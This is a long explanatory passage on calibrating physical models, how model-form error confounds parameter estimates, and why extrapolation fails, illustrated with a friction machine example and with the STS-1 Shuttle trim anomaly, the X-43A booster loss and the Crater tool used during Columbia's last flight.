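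| θ | Line at effort 1.5 | Discrepancy at 1.5 | Sum at 1.5 | Line at effort 6 | Discrepancy needed at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | +0.16 | 0.91 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.566 | 0.85 | +0.06 | 0.91 | 3.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.91 | 3.90 | −0.90 |

Measurements determine only the sum, however many the analyst takes, so statisticians call θ and the discrepancy *confounded*. How the sum is divided between them then depends on the prior. Under a zero-mean prior, a small discrepancy that changes sign is more plausible than a large one that stays on one side of zero. If θ is 0.65, the discrepancy is negative everywhere and reaches −0.43 at an effort of 4, so the prior makes lower values of θ more plausible. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that the influence of this prior on θ can persist however much data analysts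 collect.

The division doesn't matter for a prediction inside the range. At an effort of 1.5, all three rows give 0.91, and O'Hagan found that this prediction improved with more data. The discrepancy term removes the fitted line's 6% error without anyone having to identify friction as the cause.

The discrepancy term helps little at an effort of 6, because the nearest measurements are two units away. The expected discrepancy falls back towards zero, and the prediction returns to the calibrated line. The width of the error band comes mainly from the prior. If θ is near 0.566, the central prediction is about 3.40, nearly as wrong as before, though with a wider band. O'Hagan considered the result at 6 acceptable but found that predictions got worse at higher efforts. At an effort of 20, the line gives 11.3, but the machine produces 6.5.

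Knowing the true efficiency, θ = 0.65, would not by itself make the prediction accurate. With no allowance for friction, the model predicts work of 3.90 at an effort of 6, which is 30% too high. The best value of θ for that prediction is 0.50, which is not the true efficiency. O'Hagan notes that one reason to learn physical parameters is that they should extrapolate better than tuning values. In this example, they do only when the analyst also knows something about the discrepancy between the model and the machine.

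### What knowledge about friction repairs

An engineer who suspects friction knows more about the discrepancy than a zero-mean prior expresses. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and negligible loss at very low effort, but the loss grows beyond that. O'Hagan built this knowledge into the Gaussian process as four conditions: the discrepancy and its slope are both zero at zero effort, and the slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5.

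The second condition resolves the confounding. The slope of the true curve at any point equals θ plus the slope of the discrepancy. If the discrepancy has no slope at zero effort, θ must equal the true curve's slope there, which is 0.65. Data near zero effort can then determine θ, so the analyst no longer has to choose between the rows of the last table. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only with realistic priors of this kind.

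These conditions are only as reliable as the knowledge of the machine they come from. If the machine also had a fault that wasted a fixed share of the effort at every level, the true curve would start with a lower slope, and the analyst would mistake that slope for the ideal efficiency.

Extrapolation requires even more knowledge, because the four conditions apply only at low effort. Even if the analyst has worked out that θ is 0.65 and that friction reduces the work done by 0.43 units at an effort of 4, the prediction at an effort of 6 depends on how that loss changes between 4 and 6.

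| Assumption about the loss beyond an effort of 4 | Predicted work at 6 (true value 3.00) |
|---|---|
| Fades back to zero | 3.90 |
| Stays at 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Keeps growing at the rate it had at 4 | 3.07 |
| Grows with the square of the effort | 2.93 |

Measurements below 4 cannot rule out any of these assumptions. The third resembles the straight line that Roy and Oberkampf fitted to their mismatches, and it works well here because this friction curve is nearly straight between 4 and 6.

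A weaker kind of prior knowledge concerns only the size of the discrepancy. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, teaching material for nuclear physicists, uses a Gaussian process whose typical size grows with the input x, here effort. In the simplest form of this growth, the typical discrepancy is eight times as large at an effort of 4 as at 0.5. This suits a model that is more reliable at low x, and it widens the error band beyond the data. It doesn't specify the direction of the error, so the central prediction still drifts back to the line.

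### The argument over identifiability

Critics of the Kennedy and O'Hagan model object that it is *unidentifiable*, meaning that even a complete knowledge of how the observations are distributed would not determine θ. Tuo and Wu gave the first theoretical description of the problem in 2016, according to the review by Sung and Tuo, one of whose authors is the same Tuo. Their remedy was to redefine the target. They take the "true" θ to be the value that brings the predictive model closest to reality on average over the range of conditions, as measured by the squared difference:

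θ* = the value of θ that minimises ∫ (reality(x) − f(x, θ))² dx

Data can determine θ*, but for the machine θ* is 0.566, which is not its true efficiency. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, consider the definition of θ* perfect for a tuning parameter but warn that θ* may differ greatly from the true value of a physical parameter. As O'Hagan's three limits show, the machine's θ* also changes with the range of efforts over which the analyst integrates, but the machine's efficiency does not.

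Plumlee's remedy of 2017 keeps the Bayesian framework but restricts the discrepancy. It allows only discrepancies that are *orthogonal* to the change in the predictive model's output when θ changes, so that a change in θ cannot imitate them. For the machine, that change is proportional to x, and the restriction becomes

∫ x δ(x) dx = 0

This condition also defines the closest straight line, so with enough data the estimate again approaches 0.566. The restriction removes the ambiguity between the two terms, but the real friction loss does not satisfy it.

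Li and Xiong tried to recover the physical value instead. They divide the difference between reality and the predictive model into an *intrinsic* part, which remains when θ is correct, and a *parametric* part, which comes from using the wrong θ. To separate the two, the analyst must first state the average of the intrinsic part over some range, which defaults to zero if nothing is known. For the machine, the true average for efforts between 0 and 4 is −0.15. With unlimited data, assuming zero over that range would give an efficiency of 0.575, while assuming zero only for efforts between 0 and 1, where friction is small, would give 0.629. The method therefore does better when the analyst knows where the predictive model is most accurate, the same sort of knowledge O'Hagan put into his prior.

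*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends another option, calibrating against several outputs or operating conditions at once. An engineer who measured the machine's heat output as well as its work would have separate evidence about friction and would not need to infer the loss from the shape of one curve.

Defenders of the original model can point out that many users do not need θ. The 2026 review of surrogate modelling reports that statisticians still widely regard the framework as a gold standard for interpolation, despite its serious drawbacks for estimating parameters. Both sides can be right, because confounding does not affect the sum of the two terms where there are enough measurements. The criticism applies to anyone who reads the fitted θ as a physical quantity or the fitted discrepancy as a measurement of model-form error. The defence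 does not support extrapolation, and O'Hagan himself says that extrapolating far from the data with this kind of discrepancy "does not work".

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, agree that existing methods largely fail at extrapolation but claim that a new version of the intrinsic and parametric division succeeds. They report accurate predictions of how mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a chip-making technique, behave at temperatures far above those in the fitted data. The new version adds a term for effects that the earlier formula treated as linear. The analyst must still fix the average intrinsic discrepancy beforehand, so one successful application shows that the assumption suited those mirrors, but not how often it will hold elsewhere.

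### Letting reliable theory carry the extrapolation

A further weakness of adding a discrepancy term to the output is that a correction learned from one output does not show how wrong the predictive model is about another. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) considers cases in which nobody can measure the quantity of interest before the decision. An analyst could add a second correction for the unmeasured output, but would have no data to fit or test it. Schroeder and Mullins ran into this problem when a correction learned from velocities missed an offset in the flux.

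Oliver and colleagues observe that engineers rarely extrapolate from data alone. Their predictive models usually combine a highly reliable theory, such as the conservation laws, with less reliable *embedded models* that describe what the theory does not specify, such as how a material resists stretching or how fast a chemical reaction runs. On this view, extrapolation is justified only if the reliable theory holds beyond doubt in the new situation and each embedded model stays within its calibrated and tested range.

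The second condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because an embedded model often depends on fewer variables than the whole system. Oliver and colleagues illustrate their process with a mass on a spring, slowed by a damper, for which they deliberately use a wrong predictive model. The reliable theory in such a system is Newton's second law:

m d²u/dt² + ku + F = 0

Here m is the mass, u its distance from the resting position, k the stiffness of the spring and F the force from the damper. Newton's law doesn't specify F, so the analyst needs an embedded model for F. That model might make F proportional to speed when the real damper behaves differently.

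Suppose engineers have tested a 1 kg mass on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, releasing it 10 centimetres from its rest position. Its speed never exceeds 1 metre per second. The table shows three new cases and the highest speed each could reach without damping.

| New case | Highest possible speed | Within the tested range of the spring and damper? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg released from 10 cm | 0.5 m/s | Yes |
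| 1 kg released from 20 cm | 2 m/s | No |
| 4 kg released from 20 cm | 1 m/s | Damper yes, spring no |

The first case is an extrapolation for the system as a whole, since nobody has tested a mass above 1 kg. But Newton's law accounts for the mass, and neither the spring nor the damper operates under new conditions. In the third case, engineers could get the missing data without running the whole system, by hanging weights on the spring until it stretches by 20 centimetres.

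Oliver and colleagues also move the discrepancy term to where the error arises, which in this system means adding an uncertain correction to F instead of to the predicted position. The correction then passes through Newton's law and affects every output, including unmeasured ones such as the force on the wall that holds the spring. Measurements of position can therefore reduce the uncertainty in the correction to F and improve the prediction of the force on the wall.

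In the first two of the process's three steps, analysts calibrate the embedded models and their corrections, then validate the result by checking whether every available observation is a plausible outcome of the predictive model with all its uncertainties. For each observation, they calculate the total probability of less plausible outcomes and reject the predictive model if that probability is below a threshold such as 5% or 1%. For a normal distribution, the probability is 4.6% when the observation is two standard deviations from the prediction, so they would reject the model at the 5% threshold but not at the 1% threshold. A model with a very vague correction would pass easily because almost any observation would be plausible under it.

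In the third step, *predictive assessment*, analysts therefore check whether the earlier steps were demanding enough for this quantity of interest. They use sensitivity analysis to find which embedded models the quantity depends on. If it depends heavily on the damper force at high speed and the tests were run at low speed, agreement with those tests is not enough. Analysts draw on knowledge of the system as well as statistics in this step, and Oliver and colleagues consider that knowledge essential to any reliable extrapolation.

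They also describe a *validation pyramid*. Its base is many cheap, well-controlled experiments that each test one embedded model. Higher levels combine more of the parts, and the top has a few expensive tests on something close to the complete system. The lower tests are best for calibration, and the top ones can reveal phenomena missing from the predictive model. The top tests matter because the analyst chooses the variables that define an embedded model's range and may leave one out. If the damper's resistance also changed as it warmed up, a list of tested speeds would describe its range incompletely, just as a list of lengths did for the pendulum.

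By this standard, the prediction for the imaginary machine at an effort of 6 isn't justified. Conservation of energy is reliable, so the work must equal the ideal output minus the losses. But the friction loss is the embedded part, and nobody has measured it above an effort of 4. More measurements below 4 wouldn't supply the missing evidence, but a separate test of the machine's bearings under the higher load would.

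### Predictive models learned from data

Scientific machine learning replaces some or all of the equations with a neural network trained on measurements or simulations. The network is then the predictive model, since engineers use it to predict the physical system and are not interested in the network's own behaviour. Sung and Tuo mention one branch, *physics-informed machine learning*, which combines data with mathematical models and makes the network obey fundamental physical laws. Its advantages include less computation and more flexible models.

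How the conditions set out by Oliver and colleagues apply to such a network depends on what it computes. If it computes only the damper force, and Newton's law is used to calculate the motion, the network is an embedded model. Engineers can then predict the motion of a 4 kg mass as long as the damper's speed stays within the range of the training and test data. If a network instead predicts the motion directly from the mass and the release distance, a 4 kg mass lies outside its training data, and no separate theory connects the new case to the old ones. Both networks could fit the same tests equally well.

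Making a network obey a physical law rules out some wrong answers but may not determine the answer engineers need. A network that learned the imaginary machine's output and always conserved energy could still assign almost any loss to friction at an effort of 6. Every prediction in the earlier table, from 2.93 to 3.90, is consistent with conservation of energy. Engineers would need a tested theory of friction or measurements at that effort to choose among them.

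## The first Space Shuttle flight and the loss of the first X-43A

Engineers sometimes have to fly a vehicle in conditions where nobody has tested its predictive model. NASA did this in April 1981 with STS-1, the first flight of the Space Shuttle, and again in June 2001 with the X-43A, a small uncrewed research aircraft. Neither vehicle flew as its aerodynamic model predicted. The Shuttle landed safely, but the X-43A began to break up 13.5 seconds after release. Engineers had allowed for errors in both cases, and the different outcomes show when such an allowance works.

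### Allowing for errors in the Shuttle's aerodynamics

Test pilots normally take a new aircraft to higher speeds in small steps. The Shuttle orbiter could not be tested this way because, once launched, it had to complete the mission, including a glide back through the atmosphere that began at about 25 times the speed of sound (Mach 25). NASA also decided to put a crew on the first orbital flight. It therefore had to predict the orbiter's aerodynamics from theory and about 46,000 hours of wind tunnel tests. Young, Underwood and colleagues, in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*, describe two allowances for error in these predictions.

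The smaller allowances, called *tolerances*, represented the least error that engineers should expect. Engineers set them by repeating measurements with different wind tunnels, scale models and test teams, and seeing how much the results differed. One measured quantity was the *pitching moment*, the turning effect that raises or lowers the nose. Engineers express it as a coefficient that removes the effects of the vehicle's size and the pressure of the oncoming air. In one set of repeated tests, the coefficient varied by about 0.006.

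The larger allowances, called *variations*, represented the greatest error engineers considered reasonable. A team compared flight measurements with wind tunnel predictions for earlier aircraft and drew curves through the differences at each speed. These aircraft included the X-15 rocket plane and the XB-70 bomber, according to Gamble, Cooke and colleagues in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties*. Few earlier programmes had set out to check their predictions, and the team used only aircraft shaped somewhat like the orbiter. Choosing the aircraft and drawing the curves took much judgement, so NASA asked the team to reach a consensus.

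Flight data for the pitching moment stopped below Mach 3. At higher speeds, the team usually multiplied the tolerances by a safety factor of 1.5. The allowance there depended on how well wind tunnels agreed with one another rather than with flight data. Tunnels that all share an error can agree closely and still be wrong, and multiplying a small disagreement by 1.5 does not reveal the error.

The engineers knew of one error that the tunnels might share. At very high speeds, the air behind the vehicle's shock wave becomes so hot that its molecules break apart, which changes how its pressure responds to compression and expansion. Engineers call this a *real-gas effect*. NASA studied it in 1974, but the computer codes of the time could not represent the orbiter's shape well enough to justify correcting the prediction. The team instead left the central prediction unchanged and tried to cover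 the suspected model-form error by adding a conservative estimate of the effect to the nose-up side of the allowance.

### Using the variations before the flight

NASA tested the orbiter's control system against the variations. Nine coefficients described the sideways and turning forces caused by sideslip (air arriving from one side), the ailerons and the rudder. Setting each coefficient to its highest or lowest value would give 512 combinations, too many to simulate under every flight condition. Engineers chose 26, which pilots flew in almost 600 simulator runs. They later used seven of these combinations for most of the formal verification. The engineers found several serious problems in the runs and changed the control system to deal with them.

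The rules required engineers to change the design if the control system failed under the tolerances. If it failed only under the variations, managers could accept the risk. They accepted it for some cases that combined low stability with strong winds near Mach 5, after simulations with the winds expected in April showed milder problems.

The variations also affected where NASA put the orbiter's centre of gravity. The design allowed it to lie between 65% and 67.5% of the body length from the front. But if the predicted pitching moment was wrong by the full variation, the orbiter could not keep its *elevons*, the hinged surfaces at the back of its wings, at their planned angles over that whole range. NASA chose 66.7% for STS-1.

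### How far the body flap moved

The *body flap* is a hinged panel under the main engines. Lowering it pushes the tail up and the nose down. The control system used the flap to *trim* the orbiter, or balance its pitching moments so that it held a steady angle. When the elevons moved away from their planned positions, the system moved the flap to bring them back.

Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, list a flap angle of 15.97 degrees for STS-1 at Mach 23.7. They describe this as twice the deflection engineers had thought necessary, which implies a prediction of about 8 degrees. Gamble and colleagues' preflight trim analysis used 11.7 degrees up and 16.3 degrees down as the extreme positions. The flap therefore came within about a third of a degree of the downward limit in that analysis, although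 the hinge may have allowed more travel.

The predicted pitching-moment coefficient was off by about 0.03, with the actual moment more nose-up. Young and colleagues express this error as a shift in the *centre of pressure*, the point where the combined force of the air acts. Above Mach 10, this point was up to 0.7% of the body length, or about 23 centimetres, ahead of its predicted position. They describe the error as "well outside variations", even though the team had widened the allowance on the nose-up side. Between Mach 3 and Mach 10, the trim error stayed inside the variations.

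Most of the other predictions were better. After four flights, Young and colleagues judged that NASA had predicted the orbiter's stability and control more accurately than engineers had for most earlier aircraft. Gamble and colleagues thought the variations had been about the right size, since most coefficients differed from prediction by a comparable amount at some point during re-entry. A method based on past errors can therefore work for most quantities but fail for one affected by physics absent from the earlier data.

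### Testing the explanation

An early explanation started from wind tunnel measurements at Mach 8 and added corrections for higher speed, real-gas effects and friction in the air. The corrected measurements predicted the flap angle well. But the analysts already knew the angle they needed to match, and matching a single angle did not show which correction mattered most.

Brauckmann and colleagues separated the effects by changing the gas in the tunnel. They used the *ratio of specific heats*, which determines how strongly a gas's pressure responds to compression and expansion. The ratio is 1.4 for ordinary air, but around the orbiter in flight it fell to about 1.3 just behind the shock wave and 1.14 near the body. The orbiter's underside curves away from the flow towards the tail, so the air expands there. A lower ratio lets the air's pressure fall further, which reduces the upward push on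 the tail and raises the nose.

Tetrafluoromethane, a heavy gas, has a similarly low ratio without being heated to flight temperatures. The experimenters tested the orbiter's shape in this gas and in air at almost the same Mach number, about 6, and the same *Reynolds number*, which compares the effects of a gas's motion with those of its friction. This isolated the effect of the gas's properties. They also computed the flow for wind tunnel and flight conditions, including chemical reactions in the flight case. The table shows the resulting nose-up changes in the pitching-moment coefficient.

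| Comparison | Flap at 0 degrees | Flap at 16.3 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas compared with air, measured | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Flight compared with wind tunnel, computed | 0.040 | 0.028 |

The changes for a lowered flap are close to the 0.03 error on STS-1 and exceed the measurement uncertainty of about 0.006 in air and 0.004 in the heavy gas. Tests in helium, whose ratio of specific heats is 1.67, gave a nose-down error instead. This supports the explanation, because raising the ratio had the opposite effect to lowering it.

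To find the effect of speed alone, the analysts computed the flow at Mach 24 with the ratio of specific heats held at 1.4. The pressures under the orbiter differed only slightly from those at Mach 10. Changing the ratio made a much larger difference, so real-gas effects were the main cause and Mach number was a minor one. The two methods still give different results when the flap is at zero. In the computation, the flap was more effective in flight than in the wind tunnel, while an earlier analysis of flight data had shown that its effectiveness was predicted well. Brauckmann and colleagues did not resolve this disagreement.

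Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene, in *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994), also attributed the anomaly to real-gas chemistry. Their computed flap angles were within 10% of those in flight, a large improvement on a prediction that was wrong by half. But a 10% error at 16 degrees is 1.6 degrees, so NASA could not have relied on even this later method to determine whether the flap would stay within its 16.3-degree limit.

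The main error on STS-1 was therefore in the form of the predictive model. Engineers had matched the tunnel tests to flight by Mach number, Reynolds number and, above Mach 15, a parameter for friction effects. None of these describes the chemistry of hot air, so the tested conditions left out the variable that mattered, as with the pendulum's amplitude. More tests in the same gas would have made the results more repeatable without correcting them. Tests in a heavy gas might have helped, and a 1969 NASA report had already described using tetrafluoromethane to simulate real-gas effects. But Young and colleagues maintain that neither the facilities nor the theory available before STS-1 could predict these effects accurately.

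### The loss of the first X-43A

NASA built the X-43A to test a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. The X-43A was 3.7 metres long and weighed about 1,400 kilograms. A B-52 carried it aloft on the nose of a booster, a modified first stage of the Pegasus rocket. The booster was supposed to accelerate the X-43A to its test speed, but went out of control long before reaching that speed.

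*Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), by the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board, is the main public account of the loss. The booster's motor ignited 5.2 seconds after release, and the vehicle began to pitch up at 8 seconds. At about 11.5 seconds, it started to roll from side to side 2.5 times a second, and each roll went further than the last. The motor that turned the rudder stalled at 13 seconds, and half a second later the right elevon broke under the load. Range control destroyed the vehicle at 48.6 seconds.

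When control failed, the booster was at about 6.8 kilometres, whereas a Pegasus would typically have reached 12 by then. NASA chose the lower trajectory because of limits on the weight that the B-52 could carry. Near the speed of sound, the *dynamic pressure* on the booster, the pressure due to the air's motion, was 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 for a Pegasus. The force on a fin is proportional to this pressure, so each degree of fin movement produced roughly twice the force it would have on a Pegasus.

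Engineers had an earlier warning in March 1999, when a Pegasus carrying the WIRE satellite swung widely in roll and then in yaw and pitch near the speed of sound, before recovering and reaching orbit. They then changed the autopilot and improved their models of the aerodynamics and of the actuators that move the fins. Later Pegasus flights succeeded, but they all flew at higher altitudes and lower dynamic pressures than the X-43A's booster, so their success was weak evidence that the models were accurate under the booster's conditions.

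### The margin that disappeared

An autopilot senses a roll and moves the fins to correct it. *Gain* describes how strongly the whole system, including the air flowing over the fins, responds to a given roll. If the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and the oscillation grows. The *gain margin* is how much the gain could rise before this happens. Engineers state it in decibels (dB), and a margin of 6 dB means the gain could double.

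| Calculation for roll | Gain margin | Factor by which the gain could rise |
|---|---|---|
| Preflight prediction | 8 dB | 2.5 |
| Minimum requirement | 6 dB | 2.0 |
| Corrected models, nominal inputs | Less than 2 dB | Less than 1.26 |

Correcting the models removed more than 6 of the predicted 8 dB, but the vehicle remained stable in the calculation. The investigators reproduced the loss of control only when they also varied the inputs. They concluded that reproducing the accident required all the identified model errors as well as the input variations, so wider input ranges alone would not have revealed the danger.

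The main errors were in the models of the fin actuators and the aerodynamics. Engineers had misrepresented some of the actuators' electronic and mechanical parts and underestimated how much the mechanism flexed under load. In the aerodynamic model, they had made a mistake entering wind tunnel data, misread other results because they had too few measurements, and left out how heat protection changed the vehicle's outer shape. Errors in the mass properties contributed less. The investigators also listed the aerodynamics of the moving vehicle and the interaction between its flexible structure and its controls, but could not confirm that either contributed.

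The board also found that the engineers had not varied the inputs enough in their models of the aerodynamics, fin actuators and control system. NASA withheld the detailed findings under export controls, so the public report omits how the engineers chose the input ranges and how large each model error was. Readers can see the combined effect of the model corrections on the margin, but not which correction had the largest effect.

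The board's "modeling inaccuracies" also cover more than model-form error, because the board counts data as part of a model. Leaving out the changes in outer shape was an error of form. Underestimating the flexibility of the actuators could have been a wrong coefficient in an otherwise adequate equation, and the data-entry mistake gave the model wrong values. The board's figures show that wrong models used up most of the margin, but we cannot tell from them how much of that loss came from form and how much from coefficients. Reproducing the accident also does not prove that the corrected models were complete, because varying the inputs can compensate for an effect still missing from the equations, as it can in calibration.

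### When spare capacity protects against an error

The Shuttle's spare flap travel compensated for the missing chemistry because that chemistry affected the vehicle through its pitching moment, which the flap could change. The control system sensed the imbalance and lowered the flap until the moments balanced, without needing to identify the cause. The same travel could have corrected for a misplaced payload or an error in the wing's lift, as long as the total imbalance was small enough for the flap to offset.

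The flap's spare travel also depended on where NASA put the centre of gravity. Putting it at the rear limit of 67.5% instead of 66.7% would have moved it back about 26 centimetres and added a nose-up moment slightly larger than the aerodynamic error. If the flap's effect stayed proportional to its angle, it would have needed another 9 degrees, for a total of about 25. The elevons could have supplied some of the correction, but above Mach 10 the designers limited their downward movement to 10 degrees to reduce heating. Although the variations underestimated the error, they helped to protect STS-1 because they had led NASA to keep the centre of gravity further forward.

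Spare flap travel cannot compensate for every effect of an error. Lowering the flap restored the balance but also changed the flap's heating, which Young and colleagues list among the design concerns that depend on trim. The flap also could not correct a second error on STS-1, in the predicted effect of the small jets that turned the orbiter. During its first banked turn, the orbiter swung up to 4 degrees sideways to the airflow, when simulations had predicted only 1 degree. The oscillation died out, but that depended on how well the controls handled roll and yaw.

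The Shuttle's body flap could move through a certain range whatever the model predicted, and the model affected only the estimate of how much of that range the flight would use. The X-43A's 8 dB gain margin, by contrast, came entirely from a model calculation. When investigators corrected the model, they found that most of the margin had never existed. Raising the requirement from 6 to 8 dB would not have stopped the flight, because the design would still have met it on paper.

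A much larger required margin might have helped. If the model errors had still reduced the margin by about 6 dB, a design with a predicted margin of 12 dB would have had about 6 dB left. But the faulty model gave engineers no reason to require 12 dB, and the errors could have reduced the margin by more in another design. A safety factor can cover an error in the model used to calculate it only if the factor is larger than the error, and engineers need evidence from outside the model to judge whether it is.

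As the rolling grew, the rudder had to move further, and the force of the air on it exceeded the preflight prediction and stalled its motor. The board traced this underestimate to modelling errors too. The engineers had used faulty models to predict both the vehicle's stability and the strength its rudder motor needed, so the rudder was not an independent safeguard.

NASA also removed one danger before STS-1 by changing the flight plan. In January 1980, wind tunnel tests showed that the orbiter's stability near Mach 6 differed greatly from the prediction. Its response to sideslip was sometimes linear over only half a degree, but earlier tests had used steps of at least one degree. Simulations then showed that the orbiter could lose control if it reversed its bank at that speed in unfavourable winds, so NASA moved the manoeuvre to another part of the descent. The X-43A's flight plan had instead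 become more dangerous, because the B-52's weight limit pushed the trajectory into denser air than any Pegasus had flown through at that speed. After the accident, investigators tested the fin actuators mechanically and put a 6% scale model in a wind tunnel. Similar tests before the flight could have exposed some of the errors while engineers still had time to reduce the autopilot's gain.

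## The debris tool used during Columbia's last flight

The Space Shuttle Columbia lifted off on mission STS-107 on 16 January 2003. After 82 seconds, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had to work out whether the wing could survive re-entry. Their main tool was Crater, a formula tested only on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. They judged that the foam had not broken through the wing's heat protection. On 1 February, Columbia broke up during re-entry and its seven crew members died.

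### What Crater computed

Brittle tiles protected the underside of the orbiter from the heat of re-entry, and Crater estimates how deep a piece of debris will dig into them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the formula, here with slightly different symbols:

p = 0.0195 × d × (L/d)^0.45 × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × τ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is the component of the debris's velocity perpendicular to the surface, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating. S and τ are the tile's compressive strength and density. For debris of a fixed shape, the predicted depth is proportional to the debris's size. Doubling the excess speed, V − V*, increases the depth by 59%.

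Crater began in 1966 as an equation for the damage that micrometeoroids might do to Apollo spacecraft. Engineers adapted it to Shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. They checked it against tests that dropped ice on tiles in 1978 and fired foam at tiles in 1979 and 1999. The largest test piece was 3 cubic inches (about 50 cubic centimetres), and each test used a single tile instead of a group of tiles as installed on the orbiter. Nobody tested larger debris, because engineers did not believe any could hit the orbiter. Until STS-107, they normally used Crater before a launch to assess small debris, usually ice on the tank.

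| Property | Tests or stated range | STS-107 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic inches) | Up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |

The foam's proportions, density and speed were all inside the stated ranges. Its diameter was only three times the upper limit, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. The stated ranges would also allow a cylinder 2 inches wide and 40 inches long, which has over 40 times the volume of anything tested. A list of separate ranges can therefore make the validation domain look much larger than it is.

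### Why the engineers discounted the prediction

Boeing's analysts worked through the weekend after the launch. They estimated from film of the strike that the foam measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches, and that it hit at about 750 feet (230 metres) per second at an angle of less than 20 degrees. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. He did not consult the more experienced engineers in California who had handled Crater analyses until that month.

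Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the depth in tests with small projectiles and did not model the dense bottom layer of the tile, which is much stronger than the rest. The team judged that the real damage would be milder and assumed that the foam had not penetrated the orbiter's skin.

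Boeing's report to NASA described Crater as "designed to be conservative", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. The engineers' slide, *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*, is less reassuring than its title. It says Crater had overestimated penetration of the tile's coating, but the decision depended on how deep the foam would go after breaking the coating. The slide also says that foam can do significant damage once it gets through the coating, and that small differences in energy then matter a great deal. Some of the evidence came from the data that engineers had used to create Crater, so it was not an independent check.

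The argument about the dense bottom layer was better, because a stronger layer resists debris of any size. But the board's account gives no estimate of how much the layer would reduce the penetration depth. Omitting the layer would make the prediction too pessimistic, but other omitted effects could make it too optimistic.

### The tool for the leading edge

Crater did not apply to the front edge of the wing, which was made of curved panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard, heat-resistant composite. For these panels, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long. It was meant to help designers make the panels thick enough to withstand ice, which they then considered the only realistic threat.

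The formula predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. A separate analysis of the foam's possible paths produced 15 combinations of place and angle. Twelve were strikes on the tiles and only one was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Taken literally, the two analyses predicted a hole in that case. The team concluded that, because foam is less dense than ice, a strike at up to 21 degrees would not penetrate. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analyzed the leading edge further.

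Density alone was a weak argument because the foam block was much heavier than the ice cylinders on which the formula was based. Ice is about 24 times as dense as the foam, but a 1,200-cubic-inch block has over 500 times the volume of each cylinder, so it was about 22 times as heavy. The belief that foam could not hurt the panels also predated the analysis. On the day after the launch, a manager at United Space Alliance, the company that operated the Shuttle, had called the material "extremely resilient to impact type damage" in an e-mail.

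### The impact tests

After the accident, NASA and the board had foam blocks fired from a large compressed-gas gun at parts of a Shuttle wing. Kerr's *Impact Testing of the Orbiter Thermal Protection System* describes five shots at tiles on a landing gear door and two at leading-edge panels. The blocks fired at the tiles had volumes of 14,000 to 30,000 cubic centimetres, a range that includes the board's estimate of about 20,000 (1,200 cubic inches). They hit at 200 to 235 metres per second and angles of 5 to 13 degrees, and did very little damage.

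The panels were damaged more. A block of about 20,000 cubic centimetres hit panel 6 at 234 metres per second and left a crack about 14 centimetres long. A block of the same mass then hit panel 8, the one investigators suspected, at 237 metres per second and made a hole 41 by 42.5 centimetres. Kerr considers this consistent with the damage investigators had inferred from Columbia's sensor data and wreckage.

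The two results show how much the damage depended on the details of the impact. The speeds were almost the same, but the second block landed several centimetres closer to the middle of its panel and was turned so that most of its leading edge pressed on the surface. The panels also had different shapes. The testers had chosen the aiming point and orientation for panel 8 to concentrate the load, so the shot shows that foam could make such a hole, but not how often it would. According to the board's findings, as published by Spaceflight Now, the panels resisted impact much better than their design specifications required.

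### Separating the errors

Several inputs were uncertain, though the board later called the estimates of size, speed and angle "remarkably accurate". The two size estimates correspond to volumes of 800 and 1,920 cubic inches. If the foam is treated as a cylinder of fixed length, using the larger volume increases Crater's predicted depth by only about 27%. The angle mattered more. At 230 metres per second, the speed perpendicular to the surface is about 60 metres per second for a strike at 15 degrees and 79 for one at 20 degrees. The engineers' slide lists 61 metres per second as the speed at which a 3-cubic-inch piece breaks the coating. With that threshold, Crater would predict damage at 20 degrees but none at 15.

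The most important unknown was where the foam had hit, because this determined which formula applied. Photographs of the wing in orbit might have shown the location and the damage itself. The board counted three requests for such images, which managers declined to seek, and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. The crew could not see the relevant panels from inside the orbiter and would have needed a spacewalk to inspect them.

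Better inputs would not have made the formulas reliable for such a large block. The board considered Crater's precision unknown outside its validated limits. More detailed computer codes for impacts could handle a wider range of debris, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them for this purpose because checking them against tests would have taken too long.

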